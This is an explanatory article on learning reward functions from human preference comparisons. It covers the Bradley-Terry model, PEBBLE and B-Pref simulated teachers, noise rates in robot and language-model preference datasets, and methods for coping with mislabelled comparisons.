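# Learning reward functions from noisy and inconsistent human preference labels

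## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, on tasks for which nobody has a formula for good behaviour. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent and say which clip is better. A neural network fitted to their answers serves as the reward function, and the agent learns to maximise that reward. Some answers will be wrong, but the procedure is the same and is easier to explain if we first assume that every answer is correct.

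In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a state at each time step (for a simulated robot, mostly the positions and velocities of its parts) and chooses an action, such as a set of motor commands. It chooses according to its policy, usually a neural network that gives a probability distribution over actions. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a numerical reward. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return. The agent learns what the task is only through the reward, so somebody has to write a good reward function.

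This is harder than it sounds. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that gave the method its modern form, take the example of a robot that should scramble an egg: the reward must be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. A plausible reward can also miss its purpose. Walker is a simulated two-legged figure whose standard reward pays for an upright torso and forward speed. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found that an agent trained on this reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 comparisons by a human trainer, an agent learned to walk on both. (The trainers were the authors, who knew what they wanted to see.)

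Demonstrations are one alternative, but few people can demonstrate how a body with many joints and a nonhuman shape should move. A person could also give the reward directly, but this would take hundreds or thousands of hours of watching. Fitting a reward model to a limited number of judgements avoids most of that work. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

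Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores, and report that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them, though they give no figures for this. In their experiments on simulated robots, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict each clip's true total reward, probably because the scale of those totals varies so much. On Atari games, where they clipped the rewards and so removed most of the variation in scale, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

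### Segments, labels and the reward model

Annotators compare segments, which are short sequences of consecutive states and actions cut from the agent's behaviour. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, segments lasted one to two seconds, and contractors needed three to five seconds per answer. A longer segment gives the reward model more information overall but less per frame, and with very short segments, annotators spent most of their time working out what was happening. As a compromise, the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to segment length.

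A preference label is the recorded answer: (1, 0) if the first segment is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) if they are equally good. Annotators may also reply that they cannot tell, in which case the pair is excluded from the data. The contractors' labels reflected their interpretation of a goal someone else had written, rather than their own taste. For the walking robot, they were instructed to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height to break near-ties.

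The reward model is a neural network that takes one state and one action and outputs one number, the predicted reward for that step. In PEBBLE it has three layers of 256 units, and a final squashing function keeps its output between −1 and 1. No annotator ever supplies a target for a single step, so the fit has to go through the segment as a whole. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of segment A, and R(B) likewise for B. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have long used to rank competitors from the results of their matches, then gives the probability that an annotator prefers A:

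P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. The reward model's prediction also depends only on the gap between two segments' rewards, so adding the same constant to every step would not change it if the segments are equal in length. Labels therefore leave the zero point of the reward undetermined, and Christiano and colleagues normalize the learned reward to zero mean and a constant spread before the agent uses it.

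Fitting means choosing the network's weights to make the recorded labels probable. The measure is the cross-entropy loss. For a pair with label (y₁, y₂) it is

loss = −[y₁ ln P(A preferred to B) + y₂ ln P(B preferred to A)]

and the training procedure minimises its average over all the labelled pairs. Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 3 over segment A and to 1 over segment B. With exp(3) ≈ 20.09 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, the probability that the annotator prefers A is 20.09 / 22.80, or about 0.88, which leaves 0.12 for B. If A really is the better segment, the three possible labels cost the following:

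| Recorded label | Loss |
|---|---|
| A better (correct) | −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13 |
| B better (wrong) | −ln 0.12 ≈ 2.13 |
| Equal | half of each, ≈ 1.13 |

For a label with a clear winner, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−z)), where the margin z is the summed predicted reward of the segment the label favours minus that of the other segment. If the correct label has a margin of 2, the wrong one has a margin of −2, and their losses differ by exactly 2. To reduce the loss, training raises the predicted rewards along the favoured segment and lowers them along the other. When the label is a tie, training moves the two sums closer together.

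One label gives very little information about any particular step, because a fifty-step segment can reach the same total reward in many ways. The network learns sensible values for single steps only because similar states appear in many different pairs, sometimes in the preferred segment and sometimes in the rejected one. The learned reward can even be easier to learn from than the true reward. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, agents trained using 1,400 error-free labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers tentatively suggest that the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually comes just before success.

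Reward models for language models use the same loss on pairs of responses to a prompt. The network gives each whole response a single score, and the two scores replace R(A) and R(B).

### The training loop

As an agent improves, it soon reaches states that appear in none of the early clips, so annotators have to keep labelling while it trains. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the labels at the start. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so its rallies repeated endlessly. The agent was maximising a reward model that had captured only part of the true reward.

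PEBBLE is the standard implementation of the loop. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call it the "most widely-adopted backbone" of the field and build *RIME*, their method for coping with wrong labels, on it. An untrained policy moves at random, and clips of random movement look alike and are hard to judge, so PEBBLE first trains the agent to seek variety, without an annotator. For each state, it finds the k-th nearest of all the states stored so far and rewards the agent with the logarithm of the distance to it, so unfamiliar states get higher rewards. This unsupervised pre-training lasts 10,000 steps in the original experiments. The policy and the stored experience carry over into the main loop, which runs as follows.

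1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy. Every step goes into a store called the replay buffer, together with the reward that the current reward model predicts for it.
2. At fixed intervals the program picks pairs of segments to show. On Walker, with a total budget of 1,400 labels, it picks 140 pairs every 20,000 steps, roughly every twenty episodes. It draws a large batch of random pairs and keeps those for which the predicted preference is closest to fifty-fifty.
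3. The annotator labels the pairs, and the labels join all the earlier ones.
4. The program refits the reward model to the whole collection by minimising the cross-entropy loss. PEBBLE in fact trains an ensemble, three reward models on the same labels, to make the fit more stable.
5. The new reward model recomputes the reward of every step in the replay buffer.
6. The learning algorithm updates the policy on random samples from the buffer, and the agent goes back to acting.

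The method's efficiency depends on step 5. PEBBLE updates its policy with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from experience gathered under earlier policies. SAC trains a second network, the Q-function, to estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state, and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. The training target for the Q-function is the stored reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the stored rewards came from several generations of the reward model, the targets would be inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience and discard it afterwards, but need far more interaction with the environment. On Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that relabelling the buffer improved performance significantly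 and that pre-training improved it further.

The evidence for the choice of pairs in step 2 is more mixed. Ideally, a program would choose the pair whose label would improve the agent most, but nobody can compute which pair that is. Programs instead choose pairs whose label is uncertain, either because the predicted preference is near fifty-fifty or because the members of an ensemble disagree. Both methods beat random choice on Quadruped, but neither helped on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks. Christiano and colleagues, who selected pairs by disagreement, found that it hurt on some tasks. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) report that selecting uncertain pairs on Quadruped produced more "equal" labels than the other schemes did, yet the agents earned higher returns. They suggest that uncertain pairs carry more information for the reward model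 even when the answer is a tie.

### Test environments and scores

Researchers mostly test these methods on tasks that already have a reward, which they hide from the agent. A simulated teacher, a short program that replaces the human annotator, adds up this ground-truth reward over each segment and labels the segment with the larger sum as better. Experimenters then score the trained agent using the same hidden reward or a measure of success that comes with the task. This setup is fast and repeatable, and it lets experimenters add any kind of error to the labels. It also makes very large numbers of labels practical. PEBBLE had budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 labels for two of its robot-arm tasks; at three to five seconds per label, the larger budget would take a person about 40 to 70 hours.

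Two collections of tasks dominate. One is the *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), in which simulated bodies must balance, walk, run or swim. Cheetah, a two-legged runner, earns reward in proportion to its forward speed, up to 10 metres per second. In nearly every task the reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so an episode's undiscounted return lies between 0 and 1,000. According to *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the same software, a perfect 1,000 is usually out of reach, but any score below 800 is clearly sub-optimal. The fixed length also helps preference learning. In many older robot tasks the episode ends when the robot falls over, which itself gives the agent information about the goal. Christiano and colleagues had to remove such endings from their tasks so that the labels would be the only guidance.

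With 1,400 labels from an error-free simulated teacher, PEBBLE reached the same returns on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped as SAC trained on the true reward. Many later papers report such comparisons as a normalised return, which is the agent's return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward.

The manipulation tasks come from Meta-World, which has 50 of them for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or sweeping an object into a hole. Policies on these tasks are usually scored by success rate, the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task, because the size of the reward does not directly show how successful a policy is (*Meta-World*, 2019). Success typically means that the object ends up close enough to its goal position. The simulated teacher still labels by reward, so the labels and the final score use different measures.

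McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that a new set of reward functions had at some point overwritten Meta-World's original set without documentation. When the task is to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the old reward reaches around 1,200 per step, while the new one has a maximum of 10. Every algorithm they trained on many tasks at once did better with the new set, and they warn against comparing results across the two. PEBBLE used a newer, normalised version. In preference learning, the version may affect the labels as well as the results, because a simulated teacher that adds up a different reward can prefer a different segment.

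## Where wrong and conflicting labels come from

Papers on preference learning use "noise" for at least four different things, and a fix for one can be useless for another.

The simplest source of wrong labels is a slip, where the annotator presses the wrong key or stops paying attention and marks the worse segment as preferred. Slips can happen on any pair, even when the better segment is obvious.

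Near-ties are pairs whose segments are about equally good. An annotator who has to pick the better segment chooses almost at random, so two annotators may well disagree even though neither has misjudged the segments by much.

Annotators also contradict themselves over time. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who sees the same pair of robot clips on two occasions and answers differently. The annotator may have been tired, or may have changed their mind about what good behaviour looks like after a few hundred clips.

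Lastly, annotators may judge by different criteria. Yuan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one person prefers the first clip, another prefers the second, a third calls it a tie and a fourth gives no label. They argue that people mostly agree on whether the robot completed its task and differ more over qualities such as smoothness and efficiency, but they report no measured rates of agreement. When a language model provides the labels, its implicit criteria can also differ from what people intended or vary with the prompt.

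### What the Bradley-Terry model already allows for

The Bradley-Terry model never gives the better segment a probability of exactly 1, so it allows for some wrong labels. These become more common as the gap in summed reward between the two segments shrinks. If the gap is 0.5, the better segment wins with probability 0.62, and an annotator who behaves as the model assumes and labels that pair twice will give two different answers 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38). With enough labels, the fitted gap still converges to the true gap, because that is the gap that reproduces the 62:38 split.

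Slips, such as hitting the wrong key, don't become rarer as the reward gap between two responses grows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a wrong label at a gap of 10 is about 1 in 22,000. An annotator who hits the wrong key once in ten answers will still get one in ten of these easy pairs wrong.

The model also cannot represent differing criteria, because it has only one reward function. Suppose half the annotators care about a robot's speed and the other half about a steady gait. When they compare a fast, wobbly clip with a slow, steady one, the labels split evenly, so the best fit gives both clips the same reward. The model would learn the same thing if the annotators had found the clips nearly equal, but here each annotator had a clear preference. A lasting change of mind has the same effect, because the annotator's earlier and later labels are like those of two people with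 different criteria.

### B-Pref's simulated teachers

Experimenters mostly use the simulated teacher from B-Pref to study errors under controlled conditions. Lee and colleagues gave it five adjustable settings. For a pair of segments A and B, each H steps long, the program does the following.

1. It adds up the ground-truth reward over each segment. If even the larger sum is below a threshold δ_skip, it returns no label and discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
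2. If the two sums differ by less than a second threshold, δ_equal, it returns a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a winner at random, with

   P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B)))]

   where G is the sum over the segment of γ^(H−t) times the reward at step t.
4. With probability ε it swaps the winner and the loser.

The rationality constant β controls how closely the choice in step 3 follows the reward. At β = 0 the teacher picks either segment with equal probability, and in the limit of infinite β it always picks the segment with the larger G. The factor γ makes the teacher short-sighted by giving earlier steps less weight, like a person who mainly remembers how a clip ended. The discount factor in reinforcement learning instead gives later steps less weight. At γ = 0.9, the reward at the last step counts in full and the reward ten steps earlier counts for 35% of its value.

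The order of the steps matters when an experimenter combines several settings. A tie never turns into a wrong winner, because the program returns ties before step 4. Short-sightedness affects only step 3, so even a very short-sighted teacher uses the whole clip to decide on skips and ties.

Since tasks pay rewards on different scales, fixed thresholds would mean different things on each. Lee and colleagues instead set a threshold to one tenth of what the agent currently earns, on average, over the length of a segment:

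δ = 0.1 × (H / T) × average return

where T is the length of an episode. The threshold rises as the agent improves.

B-Pref has six standard teachers. Oracle makes no errors, and each of the others changes one setting. To compare them, suppose we have two invented 50-step segments from Walker, taken when the agent's average return is 600 over 1,000 steps. The threshold is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 600 = 3. In segment A, the agent walks fast, earning 0.8 per step for forty steps, then stumbles and earns 0.3 per step for the last ten, for a total of 35. In segment B, it walks steadily and earns 0.66 per step, for a total of 33.

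| Teacher | Change from Oracle | Label for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none (β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, thresholds 0) | A better |
| Stoc | β = 1 | A better with probability 0.88, B better with 0.12 |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A better with probability 0.90, B better with 0.10 |
| Skip | δ_skip = 3 | A better (35 is well above the threshold) |
| Equal | δ_equal = 3 | tie (the sums differ by only 2) |
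| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B better (G is 4.70 for A and 6.57 for B) |

B-Pref's main text gives Mistake an ε of 0.1, but its appendix gives 0, which would make Mistake identical to Oracle. Earlier in training, with an average return of 200, the threshold would be 1 and Equal would have labelled A better.

Stoc and Mistake look alike on this pair, but they produce different kinds of error. If A led by 20 instead of 2, Stoc would almost never mislabel the pair, while Mistake would still be wrong one time in ten. The Bradley-Terry model allows for Stoc's errors because Stoc's formula is that model with the ground-truth reward put in. Mistake adds uniform noise to represent slips. Stoc's error rate also depends on the scale of the reward. With β fixed at 1, larger rewards mean wider gaps and fewer errors, so Stoc can be a much more reliable teacher on a task with rewards of up to 10 per step than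 on one with rewards of at most 1.

Skip and Equal never name the wrong winner. Lee and colleagues found labels from both more useful than Oracle's on Quadruped, which suggests that requiring a winner for every pair hurts learning even when the winner is correct.

Myopic will prefer B every time it labels this pair, and it will make the same error on any pair whose ending is misleading enough. These consistent errors are a simple case of feature-dependent noise, for which other researchers have built more general models.

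None of the six teachers represents a group of annotators who want different things, or a person whose standards change over time. Lee and colleagues do not claim that any single teacher matches a real person, and they suggest combining teachers to produce more complex behaviour. An experimenter could roughly simulate conflicting criteria by drawing half the labels from Oracle and half from Myopic, which would label our Walker pair differently every time.

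### Human labels against the ground-truth reward

Researchers need correct answers to measure the error rate of human labels. In simulated tasks, they usually treat the ground-truth reward as correct, although it too can differ from what people want.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, labelled clips themselves and compared their labels with those of an error-free simulated teacher. They knew the tasks well and the clips lasted only three seconds, so careless mistakes should have been rare, but they found "quite high" disagreement on every task. In one pair from a maze task, the simulated teacher chose the clip in which a four-legged robot was closer to the goal. The human chose the other clip because the robot had flipped over in the first. In a pair from a walking task, the simulated teacher's choice did not take a fall into account.

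The written instructions make such conflicts likely. They told the annotator to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading away from the goal, even if it was nearer to the goal than the other robot, and to mark down a walker that slipped or hopped on one leg, even if it got further. The walking reward is based on forward velocity and staying up, minus a control cost, and has no term for an abnormal gait. An annotator who follows the instructions perfectly will therefore contradict the reward on some pairs. Kim and colleagues consider the human label correct in their examples, which seems right for a robot lying on its back.

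Their training results also show that labels can look noisy because the reward model is too simple. They trained agents offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and scored them on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. Over four locomotion datasets, agents using a standard reward model, which scores each step separately, averaged 80 with simulated labels and 62 with human ones. With a reward model that takes earlier steps into account and gives some moments more weight, the averages were 80 and 84, using the same human labels. Part of what looked like human error was probably a way of judging that a sum of separate step rewards could not express. The averages are rough, though: on one of the four datasets, the standard deviation across eight runs was between 24 and 34 points for these agents.

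Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, report actual rates for another set of human labels, and they are startling. The labels belong to Adroit, a group of tasks for a simulated human-like hand, which in this case has to turn a pen to a target orientation. In the pen-human dataset, whose clips come from human demonstrations, 60% of the labels contradicted the ground-truth reward. In pen-cloned, which adds clips from a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations, the figure was 55%. (The student annotators in the RIME experiments, by comparison, had an error rate of nearly 40%.)

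A person who tossed a coin for every pair would contradict the reward half the time on average. Slips and near-ties can push the rate of contradictions up towards 50% but not past it, so a rate above 50% must be due to chance or another cause. How plausible chance is depends on the number of pairs and how far the rate exceeds 50%. Coin tosses would produce at least 55 contradictions in 100 pairs about 18% of the time and at least 60 about 3% of the time, but at least 550 in 1,000 less than 0.1% of the time.

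The annotators may have judged by a criterion that conflicts with the reward. For example, if the reward is given for every moment the pen is near its target, a clip in which the pen is already there and the hand holds still will score higher than one in which the hand skilfully turns the pen, but a person might prefer the second clip. Nobody has shown that this happened. Yang and colleagues credit the dataset to Kim and colleagues, whose paper describes labels for mazes, locomotion and a robot arm but none for the Adroit hand. We therefore cannot tell from its instructions what the pen annotators were looking for.

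Two more mundane explanations are also worth checking. Yang and colleagues define the rate only as the fraction of preferences that contradict the reward. If they counted human ties as contradictions, then 20% ties and random labels for the rest would give exactly 60%. Alternatively, someone may have swapped the codes for "first better" and "second better", in which case the true rates would be 40% and 45%.

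Yang and colleagues treat the contradictions as noise. To test its effect, they randomly flipped labels from a simulated teacher on four Quadruped tasks. Their method, FB-PbRL, first learns a general representation of the environment without any reward, then uses the labels to find the task within it. Its performance declined only gradually up to a flip probability of 0.2, where it still beat all the competing methods. As the probability approached 0.5, FB-PbRL and DPPO, the method they compared it with, both performed worse, and the difference between them shrank. They conclude that the quality of the human labels is what mainly limits their method on Adroit.

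The test only weakly supports that conclusion. A label flipped with probability 0.5 carries no information about the reward, so every method must fail at that rate, whatever is wrong with the pen labels. Random flipping at 60% would have a different effect, because most labels would favour the worse segment and a reward model fitted to enough of them would rank behaviour backwards.

Agents trained on the pen labels did not behave as though their reward were backwards. On pen-human, DPPO scored 76.3 and FB-PbRL 70.2, though a third method, LiRE, scored only 4.5. These scores are weak evidence about the quality of the labels, because offline training can succeed even with a bad reward. Many offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, and these recordings include demonstrations of the task. Yang and colleagues ran their main tests on other data to avoid this problem, and for the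 pen they added an imitation component to their method.

### Estimates for language-model data

Language-model datasets have no ground-truth reward, so researchers have to estimate errors from the labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that searches for mislabelled data, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Share flagged |
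|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues treat these figures as estimated noise ratios and list possible causes: tired or inattentive annotators, subjective standards, and language-model judges that favour long answers with factual errors. But Cleanlab only flags labels that look improbable given a classifier's predictions, so the share flagged depends on how predictable the labels are as well as on how many are wrong.

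This matters a great deal for the two high figures, those for HH-RLHF and SHP. Pan and colleagues work with reward models that judge one response at a time. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF suit this approach because they rate individual responses for qualities such as helpfulness or severity of harm. HH-RLHF instead records which of two responses a person preferred. It has about 161,000 training comparisons, and the count of 321,600 samples suggests that each response was entered separately, labelled as a winner or a loser. A good response that lost to a slightly better one would then look mislabelled, even though the annotator chose correctly. With almost half of SHP flagged, the classifier may have been barely able to predict which responses won. So the figures do not show that HH-RLHF's annotators were ten times as careless as HelpSteer's.

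The rate at which two annotators agree is not enough to tell whether their conflicts come from mistakes or from different preferences. Suppose two annotators have the same preferences and each mislabels a pair independently with probability ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². This is 82% for ε = 0.1 and 68% for ε = 0.2, so 75% agreement would imply that each is wrong on about 15% of pairs. But two annotators who never make mistakes would also agree on 75% of pairs if their preferences differed on the other quarter.

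Repeating some questions to each annotator helps tell these cases apart. Annotators who make random mistakes will contradict their own earlier answers about as often as they contradict each other. Those with firm but different criteria will give the same answers again and still disagree with each other. If near-ties cause the disagreement, both kinds of contradiction will occur mostly on pairs that annotators find hard. Agreement does not prove that a label is correct, because annotators can share a bias. Two copies of the Myopic teacher would agree on every pair, and both would prefer the Walker clip with the lower total reward.

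## Why a reward model fits wrong labels

The cross-entropy loss has no term for annotator error, so training pushes the reward model to fit every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Collecting more labels would reduce the resulting damage, but no number of labels would eliminate it.

### Distortions that remain with unlimited labels

Suppose an annotator prefers segment A to segment B with probability p, and a slip then reverses the recorded answer with probability ε, whatever the two clips show. A becomes the recorded winner if the annotator prefers A and does not slip, or prefers B and does. The probability of this is

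q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

The factor 1 − 2ε moves all probabilities towards 0.5. When ε is below 0.5, q is above 0.5 exactly when p is, so with enough labels the majority label for any pair still favours the better segment. When ε is 0.5, q is 0.5 regardless of p.

Label errors distort the sizes of the gaps more than their signs. Even if everyone prefers A, q cannot exceed 1 − ε, so the best-fitting margin for the pair cannot exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε). This ceiling is 2.20 at an error rate of 10%, 1.39 at 20%, 0.85 at 30% and 0.41 at 40%. A striding Walker and one lying on the floor may differ by 30 in ground-truth reward over a segment, but at a 10% error rate their labels will look like those of a pair that differs by 2.20.

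Large gaps shrink by a larger factor than small ones. If all gaps shrank by the same factor, the shrinkage would hardly matter, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best. For example, if segment A is better than B by 2 and B is better than C by 2, then A is better than C by 4. At ε = 0.1, the labels imply gaps of about 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05. No reward fits all three, because the Bradley-Terry model gives each segment one total reward, so the gap between A and C would have to be the sum of the other two, 2.83 rather than 2.05. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best fit has gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.2 and 2.4. A different mix of comparisons changes the fit, so the learned reward depends on which pairs the program happened to show.

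The distortion can even reverse the order of two segments that nobody compared directly. Let the true rewards of four segments be 4 for A, 3.5 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D, and suppose annotators compare only A with D, C with D, and B with C. At ε = 0.1, A appears to be 2.05 better than D. C appears to be 1.42 better than D, and B 1.12 better than C, which puts B 2.54 above D and therefore above A. Further labels for the same three pairs would only confirm the mistake. (Some corrected losses undo the squeeze by building ε into the predicted probability, but they need a value for ε.)

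### How hard one wrong label pulls

In practice, datasets contain hundreds or thousands of labels, and most pairs receive only one, so the fit depends on how strongly each label affects the model. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded answer. Each label therefore pushes its margin up in proportion to 1 − P, the gap between the label and the prediction.

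If the model prefers the better segment by 2, a correct label pulls with a force of 0.12 and a wrong one with 0.88. If it prefers the better segment by 4, the forces are 0.02 and 0.98. The model's confidence thus works against it, since the labels that it contradicts most firmly have the most influence on the next update. (Small-loss selection turns this around and uses a large loss as a sign that the label is wrong.)

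The same forces explain the ceiling on margins. If one of ten labels for very similar pairs is wrong, then at a margin of 2.20 the nine correct labels pull with 0.1 each and the wrong one pulls with 0.9, so they cancel. Pan and colleagues make the general point by writing the expected training loss for any input as (1 − ρ) times the loss against the true label plus ρ times the loss against wrong ones, where ρ is the probability of an error on that input. Training lowers this sum, and the second term dominates where errors are likely.

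Disagreement among ten labels for a pair limits the margin, but a single label sets no limit. The loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin widens, from 0.13 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and never reaches zero. PEBBLE's squashing function keeps the reward for each step between −1 and 1, but the margin can still reach 100 over 50-step segments, the length that Cheng and colleagues use.

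A reward model can also fit a wrong label by changing its predictions only slightly. Each label compares two 50-step clips, so the model can turn a margin of −2 into +2 by raising the predicted reward of each step in one clip by 0.04 and lowering each in the other by the same amount. A change that small would be hard to notice in the rewards for individual steps, and it affects every step, including those that had nothing to do with the annotator's answer.

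The network has ample capacity for such adjustments. The connections between PEBBLE's three layers of 256 units alone have 131,072 weights, while some of the Walker experiments with wrong labels use 500 labels. Cheng and colleagues report training a reward model for Walker for around 150 to 200 passes over the data.

### General patterns come before exceptions

Networks can easily fit wrong labels, but they still learn something useful from noisy data because they usually learn the general pattern first. Cheng and colleagues build their method on earlier research that found this order in deep networks.

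Suppose, as a simplified case, that 100 pairs all illustrate the same rule, say that an upright robot is better than a fallen one, and that annotators have mislabelled ten of them. At the start of training, the model gives every pair even odds, so each label pushes the weights with a force of 0.5. For weights that affect all 100 pairs in the same way, the 90 correct labels push towards the rule with a total force of 45 and the ten wrong ones push against it with 5, leaving a net force of 40 in its favour. Weights that respond to the peculiarities of one pair receive only that pair's 0.5. The shared rule therefore starts with 80 times as much force behind it as any single exception.

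Later in training, once the shared margin approaches 2.20, the gradients on the shared weights cancel and only those on the pair-specific weights remain. Each wrong label then contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.9 and each correct label one of 0.1, so when the network begins to memorise individual pairs, it memorises the wrongly labelled ones fastest.

Early stopping ends training between these two phases. The experimenter sets some labels aside, trains on the rest, and stops when predictions for the held-out labels begin to get worse. The held-out labels contain mistakes too, but memorising one annotator's error does not help predict another's. If a model picks the truly better segment with probability a, it agrees with held-out labels at a rate of ε + (1 − 2ε)a, so a better model still scores higher on average.

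A more accurate model scores only slightly higher on noisy held-out labels. If 30% of the labels are wrong, raising the model's true accuracy from 80% to 90% raises its measured accuracy only from 62% to 66%. With 100 held-out labels, the measured rate has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, which is larger than that difference. Those 100 labels would be a fifth of a 500-label budget. The program also refits the model after every batch of labels, so it has to find a new stopping point each time.

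Stopping early can also keep the network from learning rare but correct labels, because they look like exceptions. If only one pair in the collection shows the robot falling on its back, the network will learn from that pair about as late as it learns the slips. Early stopping may also fail to keep out errors that follow a pattern, such as the Myopic teacher's bias, which a network may learn as readily as a real rule.

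Results from language-model data suggest that early stopping alone is not enough. Pan and colleagues flipped labels in the training sets of HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, then compared 17 training methods on unmodified test sets. All 17 used early stopping, yet plain training came last on every measure for all three datasets. On HelpSteer, it explained 9% of the variance in the test labels, compared with 31% for the best method, which was their own. However, they trained small networks on fixed representations of single responses, so the size of the difference may not carry over to models trained on pairs of responses.

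### Useful randomness and rarely compared items

Not all inconsistency is harmful. An annotator who always picks the better segment gives the same answers whether it is better by 0.5 or by 5. One who behaves as the Bradley-Terry model assumes reveals the size of the gap through the split in the answers. (The unit is the annotator's own inconsistency. Someone twice as decisive would yield rewards twice as large.)

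An agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better, whenever it must choose between a safe, mediocre outcome and a gamble on a good one. Error-free labels can supply some of this information indirectly, because a segment's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. If people prefer a clip with ten excellent steps and forty poor ones to a clip of fifty average steps, that limits how small the reward for an excellent step can be. This helps to explain why simulated robots learn well from error-free teachers. Labeling errors that are equally common whatever the difference in reward give no information about the size of that difference.

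Even useful randomness in labels causes problems when there are too few labels to average. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, but with option 3 only once. They answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, so option 1 wins the single comparison with probability 0.73 and loses it with probability 0.27. Either way, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the reward gap between options 1 and 3 is infinite. A fully trained reward model therefore has a 0.27 probability of ranking option 3 infinitely far above option 1, in which case an agent that maximises this reward will choose an option worth 0 over one worth 1.

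They also prove a version of this for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons. For some three-option problem, the fitted model's expected loss on new comparisons is arbitrarily large with probability at least 0.09. The construction gives each of the n comparisons a 1-in-n chance of involving a rare option. That option appears exactly once with probability about 0.37 and wrongly wins that comparison 27% of the time, for a combined probability of about 0.10.

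The example has a separate reward for each option, so nothing learned about one carries over to another. A neural network generalises between similar segments, which should reduce the effect of any single label where labels are dense. Where they are sparse, one label can still determine the reward.

Zhu and colleagues use the same setting to explain why a single pass through the data often works well. If all options start with equal rewards, then after one gradient step each option's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their example, option 1 beats option 2 about 731 times and loses about 269 times, so this difference is about +462 for option 1 and −462 for option 2. Option 3 appears in only one comparison, so its difference is +1 or −1. Option 1 ranks first whichever way that comparison went. But the estimate is crude, because options 2 and 3 are equally good and get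 very different rewards.

Their remedy, Iterative Data Smoothing, aims to keep this caution while still estimating the well-measured gaps accurately. It alternates between two updates.

1. Train the reward model for one pass on the current labels.
2. Replace each label with a weighted average of its current value and the model's predicted probability.

Suppose the prediction has a weight of 0.7, the value they used for language models, and the recorded label is 1 ("first better"). If the model gives the first response a probability of 0.9, the label becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 and hardly changes. If the model gives it 0.2, the label becomes 0.44, which slightly favours the second response.

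The method works because the relative speed of the two updates depends on how many comparisons a pair has. When a pair has many, the model quickly matches the observed split, before the labels have moved much. When a pair has only one, the model's prediction barely moves from even odds while the label drifts towards one half, and soon there is almost no gradient left to increase the margin. The step sizes have to be chosen so that both of these happen.

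The procedure still has to stop at the right time. In the mathematical analysis of a single pair, it settles only at a tie, so if training went on long enough, the labels and the model would pull each other towards indifference even for well-measured pairs. A poor model can also make good labels worse. Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to return, at the end of each pass, to the model that had performed best so far on a separate validation set.

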